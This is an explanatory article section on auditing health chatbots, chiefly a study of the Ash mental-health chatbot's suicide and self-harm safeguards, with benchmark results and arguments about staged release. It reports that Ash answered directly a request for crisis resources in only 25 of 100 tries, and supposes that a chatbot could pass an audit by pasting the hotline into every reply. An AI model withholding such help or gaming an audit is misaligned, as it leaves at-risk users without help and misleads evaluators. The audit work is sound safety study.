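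In an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Because a physician approved every refill, the lack of reported incidents is evidence about the AI and the physician together. The state also had no robust evidence yet that the pilot benefited patients, since it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

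### Auditing a released chatbot

Once staff no longer read every conversation, a developer needs another way to find failures. Whether the FDA should accept less evidence before sale in return for more monitoring afterward also depends on how well companies can do this. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, the mental health chatbot whose earlier pilot excluded people who had considered a method of suicide. Four of the six researchers, including Stamatis, work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI.

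Ash has two protections for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot is meant to recognise the danger and offer crisis resources, such as the number of the US crisis line. A separate classifier sorts the user's messages into categories and can display a banner with similar help. The audit looked for conversations in which both protections failed.

Stamatis and colleagues drew half of the conversations at random from September 2025 and half from December. A language model read each conversation four times and flagged possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The team set aside the flagged conversations that the classifier had already caught. Two psychologists read the remaining flagged conversations, and a third settled disagreements.

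| Step | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier had missed 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed a risk. In 77 of them, Ash offered crisis resources anyway. In the other three, the users mentioned self-harm but not suicide, and Ash offered no resources.

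Far fewer conversations reached clinicians in December because the team had raised the threshold. In September, one flag from the judge in four readings was enough, which produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with. In December, the judge had to flag a conversation at least three times. The higher threshold probably missed few failures, since the judge had flagged all three of September's failures at least three times.

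Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk, so Ash had no risk to miss. Without these, the rate is 3 in 536, or 0.56%. It would be higher if some of the 456 conversations that the classifier flagged were false alarms, but the clinicians did not check for false alarms in this part of the audit.

This gap also makes it hard to tell how good the classifier is. If all 456 conversations involved a real risk, it missed 80 of 536, or 15%. But clinicians found a risk in only 1% of a smaller random sample. At that rate, about 200 of the 20,000 conversations would involve a risk, and the classifier would have missed 80 of them, or about 40%. The 1% comes from just six conversations, so the 40% is very rough. A developer can measure the miss rate much better by also sending clinicians a random selection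 of the conversations that its classifier caught.

### How much the random sample rules out

The judge could have missed risky conversations too, and then no clinician would have read them. To check this, Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without knowing how the judge or the classifier had labeled them. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in each.

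By the rule of three, finding no failures in 600 conversations puts an upper limit of 0.5% on the share of all conversations in which a user is at risk and gets no crisis resources. But users are at risk in only about 1% of conversations, so a chatbot that never offered crisis resources would fail in about 1% of conversations. The 0.5% limit therefore still allows for failure in about half of the conversations where a user is at risk.

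For users at risk, the important figure is how often Ash fails in conversations like theirs, and the sample has only six of those. The shortcut 3/n is inaccurate for so few cases, but the equation behind it still works:

(1 − p)^6 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39

The sample therefore does not exclude a miss rate of up to about 39% among conversations that involve a risk. This is consistent with the other limit of 0.5% of all conversations. If 1% of conversations involve a risk and Ash misses 39% of those, it fails in 0.39% of all conversations. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a sample this size could overlook rare but serious failures. They also report that the judge's record of six out of six is compatible with its finding as few as 54% of risky conversations. This is lower than the 61% implied by the 39% limit because their interval is two-sided.

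The 80 conversations from the main audit are stronger evidence, since Ash offered help in 77 of them. But the judge had recognised a risk in all 80. The judge and Ash are both language models, so a hint that is too subtle for one may be too subtle for the other. The protections do not always miss the same risks, though. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but Ash understood and offered crisis resources.

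To bring the limit on missed risk down from 39% to 5%, clinicians would need about 60 risky conversations with no failures. If 1 in 100 conversations is risky, they would have to read about 6,000 random conversations to find that many. At two minutes each, this would take 200 hours, which a company with a popular product can afford.

Checking the judge could take less reading if clinicians concentrated on the 19,200 conversations it did not flag. If they read 3,000 of these at random and found no risk, at most about 19 of the 19,200 would be risky. With about 200 risky conversations in the whole sample, the judge would have missed at most about a tenth of them.

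### What the Ash audit leaves out

All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Stamatis and colleagues note that these users may differ from others in distress, trust and engagement. Someone hiding suicidal thoughts from their family may be especially unlikely to agree, and may also write less openly about those thoughts. A developer could compare users who agreed with those who did not without reading private conversations, for example by checking whether the classifier raises alarms equally often in both groups. If it does not, the developer should not apply the audit's results to everyone.

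The audit also does not show whether users called the hotline number they were offered, or whether they were safe a week later. One of the three users counted as failures wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after talking with Ash. A reply can therefore fail the test and still seem to help, though that user may still have needed the crisis number. A chatbot could also pass without helping, by adding the number to every reply until users learn to ignore it. An audit should therefore count unnecessary warnings as well as missing ones, and the developer should ask users a few days later whether they got help.

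The audit covers only suicide and self-harm. Stamatis and colleagues say that delusions, mania, eating disorders and substance use would each need their own instructions for the judge and their own checks by clinicians.

Before the audit, the team ran four published benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, on Ash and six general-purpose models. All seven scored close to 100% on two of the benchmarks, one made up of plainly unsafe requests and the other of attempts to get around the safeguards over several messages, so these two no longer separated the models. Such tests can still show that an update has made a model much worse, but not which of two good models is safer.

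Ash and the other models did differ on the other two benchmarks. On prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2% of Ash's replies were harmful, compared with 17% to 52% for the other models. The team tested the models without the filters and instructions that finished products add, so users of those products may see fewer harmful replies.

The last benchmark measured how directly a model answered questions about suicide. Ash was the least direct overall, but being less direct is not always safer. When the team asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly in 25 of 100 attempts, while the other models did so in 74 to 100. A developer that made low directness a condition for release could reward a chatbot for withholding help.

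### The argument from access to care

Staged release takes time, and some people have no other care while they wait. Stamatis and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6.9% of people with mental health disorders worldwide receive effective treatment. They also cite median waits of 43 to 67 days for a psychiatrist in the United States. For someone who would otherwise get nothing, an imperfect chatbot now may be better than a safer one a year later. Many of these people already use general-purpose chatbots, so delaying a specialised product may leave them with something worse.

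The argument is strongest when the product reaches people who lack care, which it does not always do. When Utah approved a pilot with Legion Health to renew psychiatric prescriptions, it cited as many as 500,000 residents without adequate behavioural health care, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. But only stable patients who already have a psychiatrist can take part. The pilot might still help others if psychiatrists use the time saved on refills to see more new patients, but the state would have to measure whether they do. In the Ash pilot too, many participants already had a therapist or took psychiatric medication.

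Critics of Utah's refill pilots disagree about how much autonomous refilling to allow. Public Citizen (2026) argues that software should not refill prescriptions on its own. ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (2026) describes a more moderate view among legal and medical commentators, who would limit autonomous AI to narrow, low-risk cases. They point out that even a routine renewal can require a judgement about side effects or recent laboratory results. The moderate view fits the evidence better, because a ban would also rule out uses in which mistakes are rare, minor and easy to correct. Utah similarly requires more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

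The risk of unseen harm is hard to weigh against access because neither the harm nor the benefit is well known. Suppose a developer could offer a chatbot to 100,000 people who have no care, and that it would substantially help 5 in 100 of them (all numbers are invented). Releasing it immediately would help 5,000 people. It would also seriously harm 100 people if the rate of serious harm were 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 people if the rate were 1 in 100. The developer could not reliably distinguish between these two rates from a supervised trial in which none of 100 users was harmed.

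Starting with 10,000 of these people would help about 500 and harm about 10 at the lower rate or about 100 at the higher one. The developer could then stop before reaching the other 90,000, but only if it can detect the injuries. A shortage of care may justify larger or faster steps, but it does not justify less measurement, because following up users does not delay anyone's access.

A randomized trial among people who have no other care would do most to settle the question. Once earlier stages had ruled out frequent serious failures, researchers would offer the chatbot to half of the participants immediately and to the rest later, with no staff reading the conversations. They would record what the second group did while waiting, including any use of general-purpose chatbots. They would follow all participants through medical records, including those who stopped using the chatbot. The trial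 would need thousands of people in each group to detect a small increase in how many got worse.

The developer should then compare the lowest plausible benefit with the highest plausible rate of serious harm. If the benefit is still clearly worth the risk, the case for a wide release is strong, even if rare events remain somewhat uncertain. If the benefit is worth the risk only under the most hopeful estimates, the developer should keep the release small and keep collecting data. The developer should also make this comparison separately for people at high risk.
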